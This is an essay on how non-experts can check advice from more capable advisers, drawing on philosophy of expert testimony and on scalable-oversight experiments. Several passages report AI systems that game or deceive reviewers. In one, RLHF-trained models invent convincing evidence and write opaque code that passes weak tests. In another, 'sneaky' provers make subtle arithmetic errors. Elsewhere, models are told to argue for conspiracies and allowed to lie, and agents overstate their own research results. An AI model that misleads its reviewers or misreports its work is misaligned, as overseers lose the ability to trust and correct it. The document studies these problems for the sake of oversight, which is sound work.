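# How non-expert reviewers can check advice from systems more capable than themselves

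## What a non-expert reviewer can and cannot see

People regularly have to accept or reject advice they could not have worked out themselves. Philosophers study this problem as expert testimony, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study it as scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. In both fields, the practical question is what the person deciding can check.

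A cancer patient must decide whether to accept the drugs, doses and schedule her oncologist recommends. She can ask for the reasoning, but *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation that uses this example, doubts that a full answer would help her much. If an explanation is detailed enough to be strong evidence for the treatment, she probably lacks the training to recognise it as such.

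The patient is the *reviewer*, who must decide whether to act on advice but lacks the expertise to produce it. The oncologist is the *adviser*, a role that an AI system can also fill. Two kinds of evidence might persuade the patient to accept the advice. *Content evidence* comes from the claim, its premises or the argument for it, such as the trial results that the oncologist cites. *Source evidence* comes from the adviser, such as how many similar patients the oncologist has treated, or who pays her. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) shows how much the source can matter with an example in *Experts*. Someone in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered. Whether you should believe it depends a good deal on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child.

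### The novice and the two experts

Goldman's own problem is harder than the patient's because it involves a second adviser. A novice hears two putative experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. Some philosophers hold that people have a default right to believe what others tell them, even without special information about the speaker. Goldman includes the conflict because this right, even if it exists, cannot help a novice who would then have to believe two incompatible things.

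Goldman calls the advisers' area of expertise the E-domain. The novice has no opinions in that domain, or none that she trusts enough to use. A patient, for example, can't compare an oncologist's recommendation with what she would have prescribed herself, as a second oncologist could. Goldman also stipulates that the novice stays a novice, because she lacks the time, money or ability to retrain before she has to decide.

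A novice can judge some of what an adviser says. *Esoteric* statements belong to the domain of expertise, and she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. For a patient, "This combination works better on tumours with your mutation" is esoteric. She may be able to judge *exoteric* statements, which lie outside that domain, such as "You live two hours from the hospital, so weekly infusions would be hard." Some esoteric statements use vocabulary she doesn't know, but others, such as "This drug doubles your chance of living five years", are easy for her to understand and still impossible for her to assess.

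What a non-expert reviewer can check also depends on her position, including when she checks. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could say whether the prediction was right, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up.

An expert's argument consists largely of esoteric statements, so it can support its conclusion for a novice in two ways. In *direct* justification, she believes the conclusion because she has gained good reason to believe the premises and to believe that they support it. In *indirect* justification, she cannot do this, but she infers which adviser knows more from how they argue. Suppose that one oncologist answers every point the other raises, and the other never answers hers. The patient cannot tell whether any of the answers is correct, but she may still take the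 pattern as an inconclusive sign that the first oncologist knows the subject better. Goldman distinguishes this knowledge from debating skill, although a novice may have trouble telling the two apart.

He lists five places where a novice could look for evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. the arguments that the advisers give for their own views and against their rival's;
2. agreement from other putative experts, which adds weight only so far as those experts do not simply echo one another;
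3. appraisals of the advisers by people who can judge expertise, including the appraisals that lie behind formal credentials;
4. the advisers' interests and biases on the question;
5. the advisers' past record, meaning their earlier answers together with what turned out to be true.

Only the arguments can supply content evidence, and they do so only where direct justification is possible. When the patient judges the performance, she is back to source evidence, even though she has been listening to arguments the whole time. (Some of Goldman's critics doubt that a novice can apply any such list without the very expertise she lacks.)

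An excellent adviser can also have no argument to offer. In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann gives the case of the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who saw the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs. Grundmann thinks lay mathematicians should have deferred to him anyway. A reviewer first sees an adviser's reputation for expertise, which Grundmann distinguishes from expertise itself because charlatans have the reputation and unrecognised geniuses lack it.

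### Is lay trust blind?

Goldman was answering John Hardwig, whose account of the layperson is bleaker. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who has not done the inquiry that supports the expert's claim, is not competent to do it, and perhaps never could be. This person cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig gives himself as an example, since he believes that relativity physics is correct but cannot read the books and articles that support the belief.

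Hardwig thinks such beliefs can be rational, because a layman can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Otherwise, most of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. But the layman loses his independence. He may raise objections, but he has to let the expert decide whether they are any good, and he may have to accept that an objection fails while it still looks sound to him. The main exception is that he may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, covering for colleagues or protecting an interest.

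In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called this kind of trust blind, or in one place "at least partially blind". Goldman objects that the word seems to deny the layperson any rational justification. He grants that she usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion (R). But she may have other reasons (R*) for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or that one expert has better reasons than the other. Watching two experts argue is one way to get R* without sharing R.

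Hardwig and Goldman are closer on this point than Goldman's reply suggests, because Hardwig's 1985 paper already allows for R* in almost the same words. They disagree about what R* is worth. Hardwig says it gives the layman a reason to believe the claim but is not *evidence* for the claim. Hardwig argues that the case for a treatment gets no stronger when a patient learns that her doctor has studied it, and that a chain of people who trust one another has to end with somebody who holds the evidence, or their trust has no basis. Ben Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this no-evidence thesis and argues that one can do so while keeping Hardwig's point about how much experts depend on one another.

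Almassi's view seems right for a reviewer who has to make a decision. Hardwig is correct in his first argument that the patient's discovery adds nothing to the world's total evidence, but she needs to know how likely the advice is to be right given the evidence she has. If oncologists like hers get this sort of decision right nine times in ten, the recommendation should raise her confidence, whoever holds the trial data. Hardwig's second argument is harder to answer. Asking one doctor about another only gives the reviewer another expert to rely on, and at some point someone has to be able to judge the content of the advice.

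### Four outcomes

Whatever evidence the reviewer uses, a yes-or-no decision about advice can turn out in four ways.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **The reviewer rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

*False acceptance* is accepting advice that is wrong, and *false rejection* is rejecting advice that is right. Benjamin Lange (2025) addresses both in *Epistemic Deference to AI* when he warns against blind deference to AI systems and irrational scepticism about them. A check that reduces one of these errors can easily increase the other.

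Suppose an adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who accepts everything makes ten false acceptances and no false rejections. A more careful reviewer catches six of the ten bad recommendations but also rejects nine of the ninety good ones, so she makes four false acceptances and nine false rejections, or thirteen errors instead of ten. Her care is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false rejection, because she avoids six false acceptances but adds nine false rejections. This threshold rises with a better adviser, because there are fewer bad recommendations to catch and more good ones to reject by mistake.

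*Overreliance* is the behaviour of following an adviser when it is wrong, whereas a false acceptance is the result of a single decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of them with novices. It distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, so someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. It also does not count compliance alone as success. A reviewer who accepts everything from an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time will get 90 per cent of her decisions right without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad.

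A false acceptance is not always a mistake in judgment. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the advice was correct, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether relying on it was a sensible policy. A patient who follows an outstanding oncologist's advice on the rare occasion it is wrong has still followed a sensible strategy, despite the bad outcome. Experiments mostly have to score outcomes, because an answer key shows only whether the advice was correct.

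### When the adviser is an AI system

Hardwig's chain of trust ends with a person who holds the evidence, but with an AI adviser it may not end with any person. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that AI systems approach expert performance and in some areas surpass it, while human experts specialise ever more narrowly. There may be nobody who can pick the right answer to a question that crosses several specialties. A cardiologist, for example, may only be able to say that the option in her own field is wrong. A reviewer in this position has no better human expert to consult, whereas the patient could in principle have found a better oncologist. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, extend Hardwig's point about dependence to AI agents that consult other AI agents, and they list among the risks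 that critical human review of such agents becomes obsolete.

She can ask another AI system, or the same one again, but this tells her less than a second doctor would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which small models estimated quantities. Across the test sets, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together. For answers from different models, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.60. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that 0.77 probably comes from the events themselves,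 since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the comparison may overstate the difference between models and humans. The result for repeated answers is more worrying for a reviewer, because she can mistake many answers from one model for independent opinions.

Training is another difference. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged answer that is accurate, so this process rewards confident assertion. The essay bases this argument on how developers collect preferences and includes no measurements of its own.

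The mechanism is still plausible, given what non-experts look at. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a novice who may judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right, separates established protocols from contested ones, and is only as confident as the evidence allows. If the raters are novices, training rewards the tone and length they prefer. An oncologist may also learn to sound reassuring, but unlike the model, she has not been trained on many thousands of comparisons to produce whatever her patients like best.

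Lange says that AI systems lack the signs that help people notice when a human expert is wrong, such as hesitation, self-doubt and accessible reasoning. The claim is much truer of a program that reads scans and returns a label than of current chat systems, which do hedge and many of which print out reasoning. But chat systems' hedging is a product of training, so a reviewer cannot assume that it reflects real uncertainty the way a doctor's hesitation often does.

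The reviewer of an AI system has one advantage over the patient. She, or someone acting for her, can ask the system thousands of questions, repeat them with small changes, and include some whose answers are already known, which a patient could not do with an oncologist.

### Testing reviewers on questions that experts can mark

To test whether a check works, researchers need to know when the reviewer got it wrong. If the adviser is better than every human expert, nobody can judge its answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) takes up an earlier proposal for avoiding this problem, called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts or anything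 the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded, and the experts then judge whether they have.

To return to the medical example, can people with no clinical training get a language model to give only appropriate advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature? These non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, and experts catch the mistakes before anyone acts on them.

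The first trial was small and relaxed the design somewhat by using an answer key instead of experts. Ten people, five to a task, answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They could chat with a model that often made mistakes. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did too well without help to count as a non-expert under the design (on the exam questions, 84 per cent against 57 per cent for the others). With the model's help, the remaining eight beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who want a piece of software but can neither fully specify it nor check the result. Experts judge how close the outcome comes to what the user intended.

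Sandwiching measures how well non-experts catch errors that an expert or an answer key can identify. Applying the results to an adviser more capable than any expert requires assuming that its errors would be similar in kind and about as easy to catch. The experiment cannot test this assumption, because the expert or answer key would miss those errors. Later experiments on reviewers often use the same design and share the same main assumption.

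## Judging the argument itself

A patient who asks her oncologist for reasons will usually get an argument, and she can check some of it. Suppose the oncologist recommends tablets taken at home over a weekly infusion at the hospital, and gives five premises:

1. Your tumour has a particular mutation.
2. Against tumours with this mutation, the tablets work as well as the infusion.
3. Your kidneys can cope with the tablets.
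4. You live two hours from the hospital.
5. You want to keep working during treatment.

The patient can confirm the last two premises at once. She understands the first three but has to take them on trust. She could ask to see the laboratory report behind the first one, but then she would be trusting the laboratory.

She also has to trust the step from the premises to the conclusion. Goldman points out that a novice usually lacks some of the expert's premises, struggles to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and doesn't know most of the facts that could defeat the argument. For example, if the tablets react badly with a blood thinner the patient takes, the recommendation fails even though all five premises are true.

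Leave that problem aside for a moment and assume that the five premises together would establish the conclusion. Suppose the patient gives each esoteric premise an 80 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The chance that the whole argument is sound can't be higher than that, however carefully she confirms the other two premises. If she had been only 90 per cent sure of each of those, confirming them would raise the figure from 41 to 51 per cent. But she already knew where she lives and what she wants, so in practice the figure barely moves. (The advice could still be right if the argument fails, because the tablets might be better for a reason the oncologist never mentioned.)

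The patient may learn more about the oncologist from the two premises. Suppose a careful oncologist gets both details right 95 per cent of the time, a careless one does so 80 per cent of the time, and hers is equally likely to be either. Two correct details raise the chance that hers is careful to only 54 per cent, while a mistake lowers it to 20 per cent. Checking premises therefore helps a reviewer much more in detecting a bad adviser than in confirming a good one. Even this assumes that advisers who get the small facts right tend to get the large ones right too, which can fail if the adviser knows which premises the patient will check and is careful only with those.

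### Plausible, faithful and verifiable explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader, *faithful* if it describes how the adviser actually reached the answer, and *verifiable* if the reader can use it to check whether the answer is right. People often ask for an explanation without saying which of these properties they want.

An explanation can have one property without the others. The oncologist may have chosen the tablets out of habit and put the five premises together afterwards. Her explanation would then be unfaithful, but this would not harm the patient if the patient could verify it. Fok and Weld make the same point about people who solve a problem by intuition and then work out a justification. Their opposite example is a printout of all the weights in a large linear model, which is perfectly faithful but which nobody could use to check a particular prediction.

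A reader has little reason to assume that a language model's explanation of its answer reflects the process that generated it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews evidence that it may not, and that step-by-step reasoning can leave out factors that biased the answer. The paper aims instead for "verifiability without transparency", where the user decides by checking the claim's consequences or a derivation of it, without needing to see inside the model.

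Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. Their standard for help is strict: the person and the AI system together must do better than either would alone. When the system is better than the person, an explanation could meet a looser standard merely by impressing the person into agreeing.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If a model reports that the maze has a way out but gives no explanation, the reviewer must either solve it herself or trust the model. If the model draws the path, she can trace it in seconds. But if the model names the nearest of three exits and draws only the path to that one, Fok and Weld expect little benefit, because she would also need the shortest paths to the other two. Much expert advice has the same problem. The oncologist, for example, claims that the tablets are better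 than the alternatives, but most of her premises are about the tablets.

Most explanations that researchers have tested don't give a reviewer a way to check the answer. They typically show which features of a case influenced the model, for instance by highlighting words in a film review that the model has labelled positive. The highlighted praise may be real even if the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reviewer who relies on it can accept a wrong label. She can also reject a correct answer because the explanation gives a bad reason for it. Even if she avoids both mistakes, a bad explanation saves her no work, because she still has to solve the problem herself.

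Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in the five comparisons where Fok and Weld thought it did, but not in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three were unclear because showing people the model's answer and its confidence worked without any explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. They classed written rationales for questions about long documents as unverifiable, and a chat with a model about similar questions as verifiable. This may be correct, since someone in a chat can ask for a quotation and look it up. But unless somebody classifies the explanations before seeing the results, the ones that helped can easily be labelled "verifiable" because they helped.

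### Early experiments with non-experts

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts questioned an unreliable model by chat. On exam questions, participants averaged 57 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the model, while the model's best score on its own was 66 per cent. On questions about a long story, participants averaged 49 per cent alone and 77 per cent with the model, which scored 67 per cent on its own.

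Participants' notes suggest how they checked the model's answers. On the exams, they came to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, so that a wrong answer would not influence their thinking. Some cleared the conversation before asking about each option, then looked for inconsistencies between the responses. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

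But their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent, faster than their accuracy. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers by a vote weighted by confidence, the exam answers with the maximum confidence of 99 per cent were right only 81 per cent of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible because they knew too little to check them. Unlike a reviewer of a superhuman adviser, they also saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked.

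Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested people who could only read the material they were shown. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and their writers had designed them to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that the 2023 version of ChatGPT had written from those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table shows how often participants judged correctly when ChatGPT's single explanation had reached the right verdict and when it had not.

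| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, the explanations and the passages seemed equally helpful. People judged 74 per cent of claims correctly with the explanations and 73 per cent with the passages, against 59 per cent with the claim alone. Explanations were also faster, taking one minute a claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by copying its verdict every time. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim.

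Explaining both sides reduced this overreliance but made people doubt correct verdicts. Out of 100 claims, ChatGPT got about 22 wrong, and the second explanation saved readers from roughly five errors on those. On the other 78 it cost them about eleven. With this adviser, the two-sided version is worth having only if a false acceptance does more than twice as much harm as a false rejection. (Whether it helps to have advisers argue with each other is a separate matter.)

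The passages fit Fok and Weld's argument fairly well, because people could look for the relevant sentence and were less inclined to follow ChatGPT's mistakes. But people were still right on only 54 per cent of the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, which is close to guessing, though those claims may have been harder. In nearly a fifth of cases, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed, and a reader can't easily tell when evidence is missing.

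Readers who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Almost anyone can catch this contradiction, even without having heard of Hughes, but looking for contradictions helps only as long as wrong advisers keep making them.

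### Training models to convince or to be checkable

Training can remove those mistakes while leaving the answers wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed people answers that small language models gave before and after training on human feedback. For questions about long passages, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and could consult the passage. For programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

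Participants approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after its training, depending on the set-up, but the answers were barely more accurate. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues counted how often participants accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Accepted before | Accepted after |
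|---|---|---|
| Passages; people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages; public ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Participants had not become careless. They took the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The problem seems to have come from rewarding answers that looked correct to a hurried reader, rather than from training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

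Training removed some of the flaws that non-experts can spot. The original reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one participant cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 per cent, was clearly laid out and had an error that was easy to find.

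These models behaved like the oncologist who takes care over premises four and five. A reviewer treats the parts she can check as a sample of the whole, and training a model for her approval makes that sample unrepresentative. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Wen and colleagues did not instruct their models to deceive anyone. Their models were tiny by the standards of 2026, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. For programming, they also had to build a substitute for human feedback from simple tests, although it matched people's verdicts nearly as well as the people matched one another.

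Another approach is to train a model to be easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They wanted a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge reliably. Ideally, the system would have both *completeness*, meaning that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and *soundness*, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could devise. Neither people nor language models will ever meet these conditions perfectly, so the researchers aimed to approximate them.

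In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trained in two roles. It was rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did. The next round's verifier also trained on these solutions, so it learned from the tricks that had fooled the previous verifier.

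Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly, although no human had taken part in the training. A comparison model trained only to get the right answer scored higher on the problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less well. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss in score from making solutions readable a "legibility tax". It may be avoidable by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution for the reader.

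The same training also produced a system that is expert at making subtle mistakes. One sneaky solution from late in training works out how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet a gallon. It sets up the division correctly but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. Every other step is correct. In a pilot with ten people, such solutions became harder to catch in later rounds, though tiredness or practice may have affected that result. A reviewer looking at a clear solution can't tell which role produced it. Its clarity helps her only if she checks the division or somebody has made sure the adviser is trying to be correct.

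The method also needs known answers to train on, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on easy problems. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Nobody knows what relative size of verifier would correspond to a human expert checking a system far more capable than she is.

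### What reading can tell a reviewer in 2026

More recent models can make a persuasive case for either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several frontier models, the truth had no consistent advantage, and the models could substantially raise or lower average belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and reported more trust in AI.

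Arguing against the conspiracy theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for it. But the side arguing for the theory got higher ratings for informativeness, which is close to what a non-expert relies on when she judges an explanation by reading it. The participants weren't checking technical advice, so the experiment bears more on plausibility than on verification.

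Replacing the human reader with a model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues had one model question another about very difficult exam problems. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. In two further tests, however, the questioner rejected most of the deliberately wrong defences.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might learn more from this than from an explanation written for her. She might see that the model guessed or relied on something irrelevant. But a model may also solve a problem without writing out the reasoning it used, in which case she can't read that reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

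A reviewer who can't see the reasoning loses evidence about how the adviser works, which is mostly source evidence. She can sometimes still verify the answer, because a model that found a proof without writing down any steps can write it out afterwards, and the proof is as good as if the model had used it. The loss matters more for advice like the oncologist's, where she can't verify the esoteric premises and would at least want to know that they were the adviser's real reasons.

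Models' reports on their own work have a similar weakness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI described asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Reviewers could check those write-ups against the measured gains. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that tests of whether AI agents can do AI research are limited to narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. In more open-ended research, a reviewer may have little evidence beyond the write-up.

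### Are polish and confidence any use?

When a reviewer can't follow an argument, she may judge it by how it sounds. Goldman gives this some weight, because an expert who answers objections quickly and smoothly may have met them before and thought them through. But he calls the sign tenuous, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do for expert witnesses in adversarial courts.

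Fluency is even weaker evidence when it comes from a language model. A person needs some knowledge to keep bluffing about a technical subject, and a layperson may hear her stumble, but a model can write fluently about almost any technical subject whether its answer is right or wrong. If its developers trained it on human approval, they also created something like Brewer's market for demeanour. Clumsy writing is no better as a sign of error, since the most accurate model in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment wrote the least readable solutions. A contradiction or a false exoteric premise is still a reason to doubt an argument, but finding neither is not much reason to trust it.

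Stated confidence could be more useful. If an adviser is *calibrated*, about 90 per cent of the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence are true, and a reviewer can act on the number without understanding the argument. Bowman and colleagues note earlier evidence that language models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training and become less so after feedback training. That evidence concerns the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, which may differ from how sure it sounds in conversation. A reviewer can't tell from the argument whether an adviser is calibrated. She needs a record of its earlier answers, how confident it said it was in each, and which turned out to be true.

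## How people decide whether to trust an adviser

A reviewer who can't follow the argument and has no record to consult still ends up trusting the adviser to some degree. Psychologists measure that degree with a simple experiment. A person makes an estimate, sees some advice, and makes a second estimate. Her *advice weight* is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

advice weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

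Suppose a patient guesses that a drug works for 40 in 100 people like her. Her oncologist says 70, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 30 points between her guess and the oncologist's figure, so her advice weight is 0.33. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the oncologist and 1 if she had adopted the oncologist's figure.

People typically move about a third of the way from their own estimate toward a human adviser's. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved roughly that far when moving halfway would have been more accurate. The best weight to give advice depends on how good the adviser is. If a patient's errors are typically twice as large as her oncologist's, and the two err independently and in no particular direction, she minimises her expected squared error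 by giving the oncologist's estimate a weight of 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 0.8.

Advice weight only makes sense for someone who had a first estimate, which a patient who has never thought about drug doses doesn't have. It also can't be used when the answer is either right or wrong. In those cases researchers usually count how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

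People sometimes trust a machine more than a person and sometimes less. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about an image and forecasting which songs would be popular. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts regularly, and they were less accurate as a result.

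*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found the opposite preference. People who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts were especially reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake.

The two results fit together if many people start with appreciation and lose it as they see mistakes. If so, a non-expert, who sees only the mistakes she can recognise, may abandon a good adviser over an obvious slip and keep a bad one whose errors only an expert would notice. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This control evidently makes people more comfortable, but it doesn't help them judge whether the algorithm is any good.

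### Following answers that people could have checked

Chat systems give people an answer to almost anything with very little effort. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how this affects reasoning in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The tasks were seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

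Some participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short rationale. The first experiment had 359 participants.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

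Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the model's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large for puzzles that anyone can check with a few seconds of arithmetic. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Participants with the AI were also more confident than those without it (77 per cent against 65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

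The participants were bad at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but these results don't show that using it was a mistake. If people behaved the same way with a more or less accurate model, having it available would raise their accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles. Most people have found chat systems to be much more accurate than that.

An obvious explanation is that people want to save effort. The second experiment tested part of this by giving some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds a puzzle. Without AI, their accuracy was 32.6 per cent, against 46.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. But among people who could use the AI, those with 30 seconds opened the chat no more often than those with unlimited time, and followed its wrong answers about as often. The effort of checking may matter more than the time available. *Cognitive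 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, cites evidence that users defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to corroborate, and expert advice is especially hard for a non-expert to corroborate.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they asked for the AI's answer and it was wrong, they overrode it 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. Their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent.

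Pay and feedback also made people better at the puzzles in general. Each participant did one puzzle without the AI, and accuracy on that one rose from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. So wrong advice from the AI still lowered the paid group's accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, against about 12 for the control group. The unaided figures rest on that single puzzle, so I'm not confident that the drop grew, but it certainly didn't disappear.

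### Giving up "I don't know"

A reviewer can say that she doesn't know instead of accepting or rejecting advice at once, and this often leads her to look for another check. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this response in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get an AI's answer.

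| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or similar, first experiment | 36% | 6% |
| "I don't know" or similar, replication | 44% | 3% |
| Correct answers, pooled over unpaid groups | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence out of 100, unpaid groups in one experiment | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Participants who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Whether they asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, unpaid participants responded "I don't know" 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without AI.

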